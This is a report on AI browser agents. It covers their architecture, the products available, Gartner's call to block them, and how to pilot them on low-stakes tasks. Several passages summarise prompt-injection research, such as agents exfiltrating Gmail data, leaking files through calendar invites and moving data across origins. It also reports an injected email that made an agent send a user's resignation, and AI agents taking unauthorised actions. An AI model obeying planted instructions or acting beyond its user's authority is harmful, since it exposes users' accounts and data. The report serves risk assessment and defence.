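# AI agents that browse the web for users: suitable tasks, and the safeguards and audits needed before sensitive use

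## How AI agents browse the web and act for users

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to complete a task for a user. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as finding a flight or filling in a registration form, and the agent works out the steps on websites designed for people. As of December 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. Because a browser agent operates the page itself, it can send a message, change a record or place an order in the user's name, whereas a chatbot with a search tool only fetches information from the web and returns text.

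### The loop

Browser agents work in a repeating cycle. Software around the model gives it the user's goal and a description of the current page. The model responds with an action, such as clicking a button, typing text, scrolling down or opening an address. The browser carries out the action, and the software sends the model a description of the updated page so that it can choose the next one. The cycle ends when the model marks the task as complete, needs something from the user, or reaches a limit set by the developer.

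The description of the page can be text, a screenshot or both. Text gives the model the page's words and often its underlying structure, while a screenshot shows the layout, and the model must then specify where on the screen to click. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions its agent needs, which closely match the steps of this loop: one for reading page text, one for clicking, typing and taking screenshots, and one for learning the screen size so that clicks land in the right place.

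The browser and the model usually run on different machines. 9to5Google (2026) reported that when auto browse, the agent in Google's Chrome browser, is working, the scrolling, clicking and typing happen on the user's device while the model runs in the cloud. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, calls it a cloud-based tool, while Google's help page describes it as working in the user's local browser, and each description is right about part of the system. What the agent reads therefore leaves the user's computer, even when every click happens there.

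Makers add some user controls to this loop. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user describes the task, reviews a plan and clicks a start button, and can take over at any point. Gemini, Google's model, chooses which sites to visit and may share the user's personal information with them. Each new page can change what it does next, so the plan is not fixed. This flexibility lets an agent handle unfamiliar websites, but it also means that nobody can list in advance every page that will influence the result.

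### Read actions, write actions and signed-in sessions

A read action, such as opening a price list or scrolling through reviews, only takes in information. A write action changes something outside the agent, such as an order, a message or a record. OpenAI has built this distinction into its Chrome extension, which puts ChatGPT inside the browser. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that the extension's Chat mode gathers information from the user's open tabs, while its Work mode can operate them. One of OpenAI's sample prompts, to fill out a registration form from an event brief and stop before submitting, falls near the border between reading and writing. On most websites nothing changes until someone presses the submit button, but some save drafts or transmit text as it is entered.

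The damage a write action can do depends largely on whose accounts are open. After a user logs in, the website usually leaves a small file called a cookie in the browser and treats every later request that carries the cookie as coming from that user. In a signed-in session, the user has already logged in to accounts this way, so whoever controls the browser can act as the user. An agent does not need the password once the session is open, so hiding the password from it does not reduce what it can do.

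### Origins and prompt injection

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading or changing another website's content. Browsers tell websites apart by origin, the combination of protocol, domain and port, so a shop and a bank have different origins, as do the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the standard example of a user who has a malicious website open in one tab and a bank in another. The policy stops the malicious site from accessing the bank's page and its cookies, even when the malicious site embeds the bank's page in a frame.

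An agent that can read both pages can move content from one to the other, as a person could. A hostile website therefore does not need to break the browser's rule if it can get the agent to move the content.

Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. Suppose an office clerk asks an agent for the prices of some chairs, and a supplier has added a line to its product page asking any AI assistant to finish its summary with a limerick about furniture. If the agent includes the limerick, the injection has worked. This does no harm, but the supplier has steered an agent that was working for the clerk. The agent can make this mistake because its model has to interpret both the request and the page, and work out which words carry the user's authority. Google warns that such text may be invisible to the user but visible to the agent. OpenAI's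 *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem to scams aimed at people and calls a complete solution unlikely.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, examined the agents in seven browsers in January and February 2026. They carried out a complete attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, in which the agent passed content from one origin to another. In Chrome with Gemini, Claude's extension and Perplexity's Comet, they found the preconditions for the same theft if a prompt injection succeeded. They conclude that in such products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Their attack also requires, among other things, that the sensitive website allow other sites to display it in a frame, and many websites do not. The study examined what agents can reach and did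 not measure how often real attackers succeed.

### What each form of agent can reach

The products differ most in which browser the agent drives.

A remote browser without the user's accounts has the least access. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's side and launched for public pages only, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It can't accept passwords, sign in to sites or complete payments, so a task that needs any of these stops. It can still send information to websites, and one of OpenAI's suggested uses is asking businesses for quotes through their public forms. Private information can also enter the browser when ChatGPT combines it with connected apps, for example by taking a tracking number from the user's email and entering it on a courier's website.

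An agent can also be part of a browser on the user's own machine, and what it can reach depends on whether that browser is separate from the one the user normally uses. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app's browser keeps its state separate from the user's Chrome profile. The user can sign in there to only the account that a task needs. Auto browse works in the user's everyday Chrome. Google states that it can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user has signed in, and that with permission it can use Google's password manager to sign in to more accounts. Brave, Edge and Firefox had taken a more cautious approach when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested them, with agents that could do less in return for stronger security properties.

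An extension acting in signed-in tabs has at least as much access. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* suggests it for reading an internal dashboard or filling out a form on a site where the user has already logged in. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, which describes the product under its earlier name, explains that Chrome asks the user to accept a list of permissions at installation. These may include reading and changing all data on all websites and reading the browsing history of every signed-in device. OpenAI then asks the user before the agent interacts with each new website, unless the user has turned that question off. The extension is therefore technically able to do much more than it is normally allowed to do, and the limits on it depend on OpenAI's software and the user's settings. Roesner and Kohlbrenner single out Claude's extension for particular caution because an extension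 can insert its own code into the pages it visits.

Some products switch between these forms during a task. Gemini Spark, a Google assistant that can use auto browse, may start in the local browser with all of the user's sessions and continue in a remote one if the user closes the laptop. In the remote browser, it has to stop at any sign-in page until the user takes over. To know what an agent could reach, an organisation has to find out which browser it was using at each point, which the product's name may not show.

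### Products on offer in December 2026

Auto browse in Chrome requires a paid Google AI subscription. Only Pro and Ultra subscribers had access until early December, when Google extended it to the cheaper Plus plan in the United States and India, McNeal reports. It came to Chrome on Android in May but is not available on iPhones or iPads. Google limits Pro subscribers to 20 requests a day and Ultra subscribers to 200, according to its help page.

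The ChatGPT extension gained its current control over tabs on 15 October 2026. Reports differ on which plans include it. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome*, writes that users on all plans, including free users, get the new features. Rijo agrees that anyone can download the extension but finds it unclear whether tab control works on every plan. OpenAI's announcement ended with the words "Available for all ChatGPT plans", which supports Gangwar's reading but doesn't fully settle the question. Digital Matters reports in *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) that the extension also runs in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, and that the Chrome Web Store showed seven million users in October. The cloud browser is a separate feature that OpenAI does not offer on the Free and Go plans.

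Anthropic offers its Claude in Chrome extension on all paid plans, but only for Google Chrome on a computer. Anthropic describes the extension as "still risky" even with its safety checks. Administrators of company accounts can switch it off or restrict the websites it may visit.

Comet is a complete browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Zick (2025), in *Comet Download*, lists versions for Windows 10 and 11, and Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*, reports a new iPhone release in October 2026. Access to the browser no longer includes access to the agent, because in September Perplexity began requiring paid credits for Comet's browser control. The change angered existing subscribers, according to Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*. Perplexity offers the credits to its Pro and Max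 subscribers and values 100 of them at one dollar.

OpenAI has discontinued its ChatGPT Atlas browser after less than a year (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days' notice that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, and directed them to the desktop app and the Chrome extension. Much of the published security research concerns Atlas, including the complete attack by Roesner and Kohlbrenner. The results show what can go wrong with an agent of this design, but they do not measure the products that replaced Atlas.

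### An example: ordering 40 chairs

A clerk might ask an agent to compare three suppliers and order 40 office chairs, within a budget and by a certain date. A full run might go as follows.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the request | The clerk's instructions, budget and deadline | Nothing |
| 2. Visit three suppliers' websites | Prices, dimensions, delivery times, return terms | Nothing, apart from the sites' own records of a visit |
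| 3. Ask for a bulk price through a public form | The fields of the form | Sends the office's name, contact details and plans to a supplier |
| 4. Fill in a comparison sheet | Its findings and the office's spreadsheet | Adds entries to an office record |
| 5. Pick a supplier | The sheet and the clerk's criteria | Nothing yet |
| 6. Sign in to the office's account with that supplier | Negotiated prices, past orders, saved addresses | Opens a signed-in session |
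| 7. Put 40 chairs in the basket | Stock and total price | The basket, which the clerk can still empty |
| 8. Enter the delivery details | The office's address and cost code | Gives those details to the supplier |
| 9. Submit the order and pay | The final total and the terms of sale | Commits the office's money |
| 10. File the confirmation and report back | The supplier's confirmation | Adds a receipt to the office's records |

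The first half needs little access. A remote browser without accounts could visit the suppliers' websites and request a price, and OpenAI lists both kinds of work among the uses of its cloud browser. From step 6 on, the agent has to act as the office.

The makers set their own limits on step 9. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars the agent from making purchases under any setting, so the clerk would have to place the order. 9to5Google reports that with auto browse in Chrome, the user has to press the buy button, but Google still lists buying without permission and putting the wrong quantity in the basket among the mistakes auto browse could make. A clerk who presses the button on 400 chairs instead of 40, or on 40 chairs from a supplier whose delivery charge the agent missed at step 2, approves an error made much earlier, in a step that changed nothing.

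Some people would have the office block browser agents for now. Others would pilot them on low-stakes tasks that expose little private data and in which errors do little harm and are easy to notice and undo. A third group would use them widely behind layered defences, meaning several imperfect safeguards, all of which an attack or error would have to get past. A fourth group would first require enforced limits, which ordinary software outside the model applies regardless of the model's output.

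## The case for blocking browser agents for now

The best-known call for a block came from Gartner, a research company that advises large organisations on technology. In December 2025 its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, an advisory for chief information security officers, the executives responsible for protecting an organisation's systems. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* quotes the advisory as saying that these officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

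The argument for blocking browser agents is that an organisation can't yet put an upper limit on what it might lose by allowing them, and should keep them out until it can. An agent working in an employee's browser can reach everything the employee can reach there. It also reads text written by strangers, and nobody can yet guarantee that it won't follow instructions in that text.

### What Gartner advised

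Gartner defines an AI browser by two features, according to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*. The first is a sidebar that uses the developer's AI service to summarise, search or translate web content. The second is the ability to navigate websites and complete tasks on them, especially in signed-in sessions. Gartner gave Comet and ChatGPT Atlas as examples, but Thurrott's *Gartner* points out that Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, also fits the definition. A ban on all AI browsers would therefore cover software that many offices already use.

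Several of the risks Gartner listed come from attackers, who could hijack an agent through text on a web page or use a phishing site to trick it into giving up an employee's credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* mentions other risks that don't require an attacker, such as agents booking the wrong flights through faulty reasoning and sensitive company data going to the AI provider's servers. Gartner also worried that employees would have an agent complete their compulsory security training, so the employer would have a record of training that the employees never did.

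Under the advisory, an organisation could still approve the AI service behind a browser if it reviewed the service, found the risk acceptable and taught staff that anything on their screens might reach the provider. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, written ahead of a Gartner summit in March 2026, Xu said pilots should be limited to users who understand AI well, tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications, and providers that cannot keep the data to improve their models.

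Two people interviewed by TechNewsWorld doubted that customers could carry out such a review. Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI said vendors don't let customers inspect their models, and Akhil Verghese of the consultancy Krazimo said the terms of service may change afterwards. If they are right, few organisations could properly use this exception, which strengthens the case for a block.

Gartner's public statements in 2026 show no sign that it has changed its advice to block browser agents for now. Xu's Computer Weekly article repeats that advice. In highlights from its June security summit, Gartner (2026) lists prompt injection among four threats in which attackers have a significant advantage. A May release on AI agents in general is less consistent with a ban. Gartner (2026) criticises companies there for treating agents as "either locked down or fully trusted", and warns that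 restricting simple agents too heavily leads staff to develop their own. It reserves its lightest controls for agents that only read from defined data sources, which excludes an agent that browses the open web in a signed-in session. The two pieces of advice are therefore compatible, but the May release makes a permanent ban on every browser agent harder to defend.

### The agent inherits the user's access

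The security company Trail of Bits published a detailed account of this problem in January 2026. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides a browser with an agent into four trust zones, areas between which data should not move without control:

1. The chat context is the agent's working material, including the conversation so far.
2. Third-party servers are the outside computers that run the model.
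3. Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data.
4. The external network is the rest of the internet, including hostile pages and documents.

Every tool that lets an agent open a page, read the browsing history or send a request moves data between these zones. Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four classes of violation, illustrated here with examples from the office ordering chairs.

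| Class of violation | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Outside text enters the chat context | A supplier's page contains an instruction that the agent takes for the clerk's |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat context, and may go on to the AI provider | The agent opens the clerk's email and reads a rival supplier's quote |
| Reverse context in | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent signs the clerk in to an account that an attacker controls |
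| Context out | Data from the chat context leaves for the external network | The agent sends the rival's quote to the attacker |

The harm grows as the violations combine. With injection alone, the testers got an agent to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. When the agent could also send data out, they could collect details from the user's chat. When it could fetch private data as well, they could take information from other websites where the user was logged in.

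That last combination worked because the browsers automatically sent the user's cookies with the agent's requests. The agent therefore gets the user's access, which for a clerk might only allow ordering stationery but for a systems administrator may include control of all the company's cloud services. In a security assessment of Comet, United Nations University adds that auditors will attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

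Trail of Bits did not name the products it tested or give success rates, so its work shows that these routes exist but not how often attackers use them. It also shows that inherited access is a design choice, since the company recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, one of several possible redesigns. The case for blocking is therefore strongest for agents in an employee's everyday browser, such as auto browse in Chrome, and much weaker for ChatGPT's cloud browser, which was limited to public pages at launch. David Kohlbrenner, who co-led the University of Washington tests, was talking about browsers that hold the user's credentials when he said that agents "aren't ready for the public", as quoted in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*.

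### Strangers write much of what the agent reads

Limiting an agent to well-known websites may not reduce the danger much, because many of them consist largely of text from their users. Trail of Bits sent a direct message to an Instagram account, and when the account's owner asked the agent for a summary, the agent leaked the names of contacts or parts of other messages. The company warns that the same kind of attack can affect any site that shows content from other people, including Slack, LinkedIn and Wikipedia. The clerk's agent would encounter such text in product reviews and in every email from outside the office.

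Limiting staff to harmless requests, such as summaries, doesn't solve the problem either, because a malicious page can make the agent do more than the user asked. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes an April 2025 test in which a user asked the agent to summarize a page that the testers controlled. The agent went to the user's Gmail account and sent its contents to the testers' server.

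### Nobody can guarantee that the agent will not obey

Prompt injection may not be fixable in the way other security flaws are, according to David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. His paper, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary form field. Developers can stop SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whether a sentence came from the user or from a stranger.

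David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Training and filters can make attacks less likely to succeed, but they add a distinction between instructions and data that large language models (LLMs) inherently lack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". Most of his advice is about limiting what a model can do if an attack succeeds, and he does not call for a ban on browser agents.

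Companies give employees email accounts even though people fall for scams, which could be an argument against blocking agents. One difference is that a trick that works on a model may affect many customers, because they use the same model, while a trick that works on one employee may fail on the next. *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?* (Alger, 2025) quotes a warning from the security company Guardio that breaking one model "could mean compromising millions of users simultaneously". Xu gave a reason to doubt this at the June summit, saying that attacks on agents through web content are hard to automate because someone has to plant the content by hand. That may slow the spread of attacks, but one planted page can still reach every agent that visits it.

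### The loss has no known upper limit

David C suggests estimating the damage by imagining that the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent runs in a signed-in browser, the attacker could do anything the employee could do in any open account, and few employers could list all of those accounts. Gartner called the resulting loss of data "irreversible and untraceable", according to Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban*. Nobody can make a patient's leaked medical history private again, for example. A block means losing the time that agents would have saved, but the employer can lift the block whenever it likes.

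Fixing known flaws does not limit the risk, because researchers keep finding new ones. Six months after the Trail of Bits audit, security researchers at Zenity Labs reported that a calendar invitation could make Comet leak files from the user's own computer. In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user only after the data had leaked, and in another it gave no warning. Perplexity rated the flaw critical and worked with Zenity on a fix, which Zenity confirmed on 13 February 2026, nearly four months after its report. An organisation that used Comet during those months could not have included this risk in its estimates. Trail of Bits also found that many browsers with agents are weeks or months behind on security updates to Chromium, the open-source software they are built on.

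The argument is weakest on when the block should end. Thurrott reports that Gartner expected even understanding the risks to take "years, not months", and thought it unlikely that anyone would eliminate them all. It told organisations with a low tolerance for risk that they may need a longer block. An employer that waits for a guarantee that an agent will never follow a stranger's instructions may wait forever, and it doesn't demand that guarantee of its staff. A temporary block needs an end condition that someone can check. One possibility is to lift it for agents that can use only particular accounts, provided the organisation could absorb the complete loss of those accounts.

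### Whether a ban drives use out of sight

The main objection to blocking agents is that employees will use them anyway, and nobody will keep a record. Security Boulevard argues that staff already paste confidential documents into chatbots, that agents are now part of Microsoft 365 and Slack, and that people under pressure to be productive always find workarounds. Instead of a block, it recommends security products that monitor agents. Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, told Alger that people might try an AI browser at home, get used to it, and then use it at work on personal devices. Chris Hutchins, a healthcare data consultant, told TechNewsWorld that the security team then cannot see which data the agent uses or where that data goes.

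Unapproved use of AI tools in general is common. An MIT study found that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without approval, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions (Fortune, 2025). In a survey by the security vendor Neon Cyber, 54.6% of knowledge workers used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. Research by another vendor, LayerX, suggests that the problem extends to browser extensions and built-in assistants, which often operate outside companies' usual controls, according to The Hacker News (2026).

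There is much less evidence about browser agents. Cyberhaven, which sells data protection software, found in autumn 2025 that 27.7% of organisations had at least one Atlas user, and that in some, up to 10% of employees used it. But Atlas was on only 1.7% of corporate Macs, so many of those organisations may have had just a few curious employees. The figures don't show whether employers had approved this use. They also don't show that bans fail, since an employer that controls its Macs could have prevented the installations. None of these studies compares organisations that block agents with similar ones that allow them, so nobody knows how much use a ban moves elsewhere.

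### Enforcing a block on managed devices

Supporters of a block can answer that it need not depend on employees' goodwill. On devices it manages, an employer can prevent Comet from running, forbid extensions and cut off connections to an AI provider. Personal devices are a threat mainly if they can open work accounts, and an employer can prevent that by allowing only managed devices to sign in to its email and purchasing systems. If staff can sign in from any laptop, a block on office computers achieves little, because an agent on a home computer can use the same work accounts and the employer has no log of what it does.

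Enforcement has become harder since Gartner published its advice. Blocking Comet or Atlas may be simple, but restricting Chrome is much harder for most organisations, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser*, which promotes the company's own competing browser. Google Cloud has made auto browse available to eligible users of Workspace, its office software, in the United States. OpenAI's agent, once tied to Atlas, now also comes as an extension for several browsers. A list of forbidden browsers from December 2025 would miss these agents. Employers have to block the functions and extensions themselves, and keep checking for new ones. Switching off an agent in the company's account is not enough if employees can install the extension and sign in with a personal account.

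Employees also have less reason to evade a block that still lets them use agents for some useful tasks. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies". An employer could keep agents out of work accounts and still let the clerk compare chairs on public websites with an agent that isn't signed in to any account.

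## The case for starting with low-stakes tasks

Comparing chairs on public websites is a low-stakes task. If the agent misreads a price, the clerk can find the mistake by opening the supplier's page and correct it in a few minutes. People who would start with tasks like this accept much of Gartner's account of the dangers. They object to a block because an organisation that blocks agents doesn't learn how often they fail on its own work, how long staff take to check the results, or whether anyone notices when something goes wrong. It can learn these things from low-stakes tasks, where mistakes do little harm.

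### Who advises starting small

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in stages, and reducing both after failures. Their advice covers AI agents in general, and its readers include operators of critical infrastructure, who face greater risks than an office using an agent to buy furniture.

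The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to "Start small" and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, it added interim advice on human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to the magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the Government of Canada asks departments to try low-risk internal work first. It names procurement as a high-impact context, so a Canadian department should not start by having an agent make purchases.

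Developers give their users similar advice. OpenAI recommended that Atlas users keep the agent logged out unless a task needed their accounts, and then sign in only to specific sites. It warned against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because hidden text can steer the agent more easily when the request is broad. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude lists the websites it intends to use and needs the user's approval to go beyond them. For work involving money, important files or messages in the user's name, Anthropic tells users to "stay close and review what Claude does". These companies sell agents, so they have little reason to exaggerate the danger, although such warnings also shift some responsibility to the user.

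Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket tested several of these browsers. In CyberScoop's *How to determine if agentic AI browsers are safe enough*, Greene advises companies to "start narrow" with three tasks, such as drafting a brief on a competitor, reviewing vendors' bid documents and arranging travel. Not all of these are clearly low-stakes. Bid documents may be confidential, and an agent arranging travel can buy a nonrefundable ticket. The advice is of limited use unless companies can tell which tasks are low-risk.

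### Five tests for a task

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published a list of factors that make an agent riskier. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* also describes how the software company Dayos prepared an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Five tests for browser agents follow from these lists and the other guidance:

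1. **Can errors be undone?** An agent that schedules a meeting for the wrong day can move it, but nobody can reliably recall an email to a customer. A purchase may create a contract.
2. **Can a person check the result quickly?** *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex agent, notes that Codex began in software development, where outputs are "comparatively easy to verify". If checking takes as long as the task, the agent saves nothing.
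3. **How much private data is exposed?** The answer has to include everything the agent could open during the task, even if the task needs only one document.
4. **How much untrusted text does the agent read?** Every page, review or email by a stranger is a chance for prompt injection.
5. **Whom does an error harm?** An office can accept a risk to its own money, but it has less right to accept one for a supplier or a patient.

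Trail of Bits found that private data and untrusted text are most dangerous together, so a task that involves both needs particular caution.

The table applies the tests to six office tasks.

| Task | Undoing errors | Checking | Private data | Untrusted text | Whom an error harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | Easy until someone acts on it | Quick for stated facts, slow for omissions | Little beyond the request | A lot | Mainly the office |
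| Price comparison | Easy until someone orders | Quick | Little | A lot, including reviews | The office, or a supplier with a misread price |
| Form drafting, without submitting | Usually easy, but some sites save text as the agent enters it | Quick for short forms | Whatever the form asks for | Usually little | The office or the person the form describes |
| Collecting invoices from supplier portals | Easy if the agent only downloads files | Quick, against a list of orders | Negotiated prices, past orders and anything else in the account | Some, from known suppliers | The office and its suppliers |
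| Inbox triage | Easy for labels, hard for sent or deleted messages | Slow, because the checker has to read the emails | A great deal | A great deal, because anyone can send an email | The office and everyone who writes to it |
| Placing an order | Depends on the seller's terms | Quick for quantity and total | Account, address and payment details | Some | The office and the supplier |

Price comparison is the best task to start with. Public research is nearly as safe, but an agent's summary can be accurate and still leave out an important supplier, and the user would have to repeat the search to discover the omission.

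Inbox triage does badly on almost every test for a low-stakes task, although it sounds like routine clerical work and Anthropic has used it as an example of a use with minor consequences. In a demonstration by OpenAI, its automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks, but the example shows that it is hard to judge a request's risk from its wording.

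Collecting invoices is harder to classify because the tests conflict. The agent only reads, the clerk can count the files against a list of orders, and a missing invoice is easy to fetch later. But the agent has to log in, and the account that displays invoices may also let its user place orders or change a delivery address.

The office can resolve much of this conflict by changing the agent's access instead of the task. Some suppliers may offer an account that can only view invoices. The agent could use a separate browser logged in only to that account. If the supplier offers only a full account, the office should judge the task by what that account can do. It could also ask the supplier to email its invoices automatically, which needs no agent.

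### How much an error may cost

Suppose an agent saves the clerk 20 minutes on each price comparison, and the clerk's time costs $40 an hour. Each run saves $13.33, or $11.33 after subtracting $2 for the three minutes it takes to check the result. If 5% of runs fail, the savings from 20 runs have to cover one failure, so the agent saves money only if the average failure costs less than about $227.

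In general, let *S* be the time saved per run, *C* the cost of checking and *p* the share of runs that fail. The agent pays while the average cost of a failure, *L*, satisfies

*L* < (*S* − *C*) / *p*

*L* has to include the cost of redoing the work. The formula leaves out subscription and training costs, which would lower the limit. Changing one assumption at a time gives these limits:

| Assumption | Average failure must cost less than |
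|---|---|
| 5% of runs fail, checking costs $2 | $227 |
| 1% of runs fail | $1,133 |
| 20% of runs fail | $57 |
| 5% of runs fail, but checking takes 15 minutes and costs $10 | $67 |

For price comparison, $227 is a generous limit, because most mistakes only take time to correct. But if the agent orders 40 unsuitable chairs at $150 each and the seller won't take them back, the office loses $6,000. With the same saving of $11.33 per run, using the agent for orders would save money overall only if this happened less than once in about 530 orders, even if nothing else went wrong.

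Rare, expensive failures are also the hardest to predict. If one run in 1,000 leaked confidential prices and cost the office $20,000, leaks would cost an average of $20 per run, more than each run saves. Yet the office would have about a 90% chance of completing its first 100 runs without a leak. The frequency of attacks can also change once attackers find an agent worth targeting, so this calculation is more reliable for ordinary mistakes than for prompt injection.

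Low-stakes tasks may also save too little to be worth delegating. The six cyber security agencies suggest that organisations consider cutting low-value processes before automating them, and IMDA notes that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better.

### What people delegate

The largest study of browser agents in everyday use is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), which covers Perplexity's Comet from July to October 2025. It classified every request that a random sample of 100,000 users made to the agent. Personal use accounted for 55% of requests, professional use for 30% and education for 16%. The most common task was help with course exercises.

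People asked the agent to search far more often than they asked it to commit them to something:

| Subject of the request | Included a search | Included a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 72% | 5% or less asked it to buy, 20% to fill a basket |
| Flights and other transport | 93% | 10% asked it to book |
| Lodging | 93% | 6% asked it to book |
| Restaurants | 74% | 25% asked it to book |
| Email | 49% | 10% asked it to send a message |

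The higher figure for restaurants fits the test of whether errors can be undone, since a restaurant booking is usually easier to cancel than a flight. Many users kept the agent away from their money but were much less cautious with private data, including their correspondence. Google's online documents, email services and LinkedIn together accounted for about a third of all requests, and most work on these sites requires signing in. Nearly a third of email requests involved deleting messages or unsubscribing.

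The study measured what people wanted from the agent but not how often it succeeded. Its sample consists of early adopters and does not directly capture use by companies. Yang and colleagues suggest that high-stakes or irreversible tasks may need exceptionally reliable agents and more supervision.

Perplexity users with a more capable agent have attempted more. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared the company's search product with its agent, Computer, by matching sessions that began with nearly identical requests. They estimate that the agent cut the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36. With the agent, users' follow-up requests shifted towards verifying and extending the results, and more requests combined several connected tasks. Three of the four authors work for Perplexity and the study uses the company's own data, as PPC Land notes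 in *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*, so the time savings need independent confirmation. The growth in what users attempt suggests that an office's list of permitted tasks may not stay short without enforcement.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers agents of all kinds that other companies have built on its models. In a sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the sample is weak evidence about office work in a browser. The percentages are also shares of individual actions, so a task that takes 50 harmless steps and then emails a customer would add only one irreversible action to the count.

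### Designing a pilot

A pilot needs a written scope. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), an analysis of 73,093 Reddit posts about the open-source agent OpenClaw, concludes that users need to set what an agent may spend, what it may reach and when it must ask. The posts described an agent that usually worked independently but often wasn't dependable. The office's scope could at first bar the agent from spending money, limit it to a list of public supplier websites and require it to ask before submitting any form. If an administrator enforces the list of sites, the clerk doesn't have to remember it.

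The choice of staff matters too. Afifi-Sabet, in *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, quotes advice to run pilots with people who cannot open the most sensitive data. Gartner's Dennis Xu recommends people who understand AI well. In many companies these two recommendations conflict, because the people who know most about AI work in IT and have the widest access. In those companies, it is safer to train a clerk for the pilot than to recruit a systems administrator.

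The office also has to know how well its staff do the same work without the agent. Otherwise it may blame the agent for mistakes that people make just as often, or credit it with success on tasks that were easy anyway. It could assign 200 price comparisons at random, half to staff alone and half to staff with the agent, and have a colleague check all the results without knowing which ones involved the agent. The Government of Canada recommends that experts occasionally do the task manually even after deployment, to see whether the agent or the staff have got worse.

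Greene suggests tracking speed, mistakes and quality. Dataversity's *Agentic AI Browsers Deliver Innovation but Introduce Serious Risk* adds how often a person has to intervene, but it is so similar to Greene's article that it barely counts as an independent source. Speed should include the time spent checking and redoing work. The office should also estimate what each mistake would have cost if nobody had caught it, because the break-even calculation depends on that figure.

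Small pilots can't show that failures are very rare. If an agent completes 100 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Reducing that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. A pilot's results also apply only to the version tested. Yang and colleagues ended their Comet sample on 22 October 2025 because Perplexity began releasing a major update to the agent the next day. If an agent changes during a pilot, the office should analyse the runs before and after the change separately.

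The office should write its stopping rule before the first run, when nobody has a reason yet to defend the project. In Computer Weekly, Xu advises stopping a task as soon as the agent behaves erratically. The whole pilot should stop if the agent even once signs in to an account, sends a message or discloses data outside its scope, because that would mean a limit has failed. It should also stop if the losses from the agent's mistakes outweigh the savings. Staff need a way to halt the agent that works even if it doesn't respond to instructions, and they should try it in advance. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to test the restrictions.

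### Whether success on easy tasks carries over

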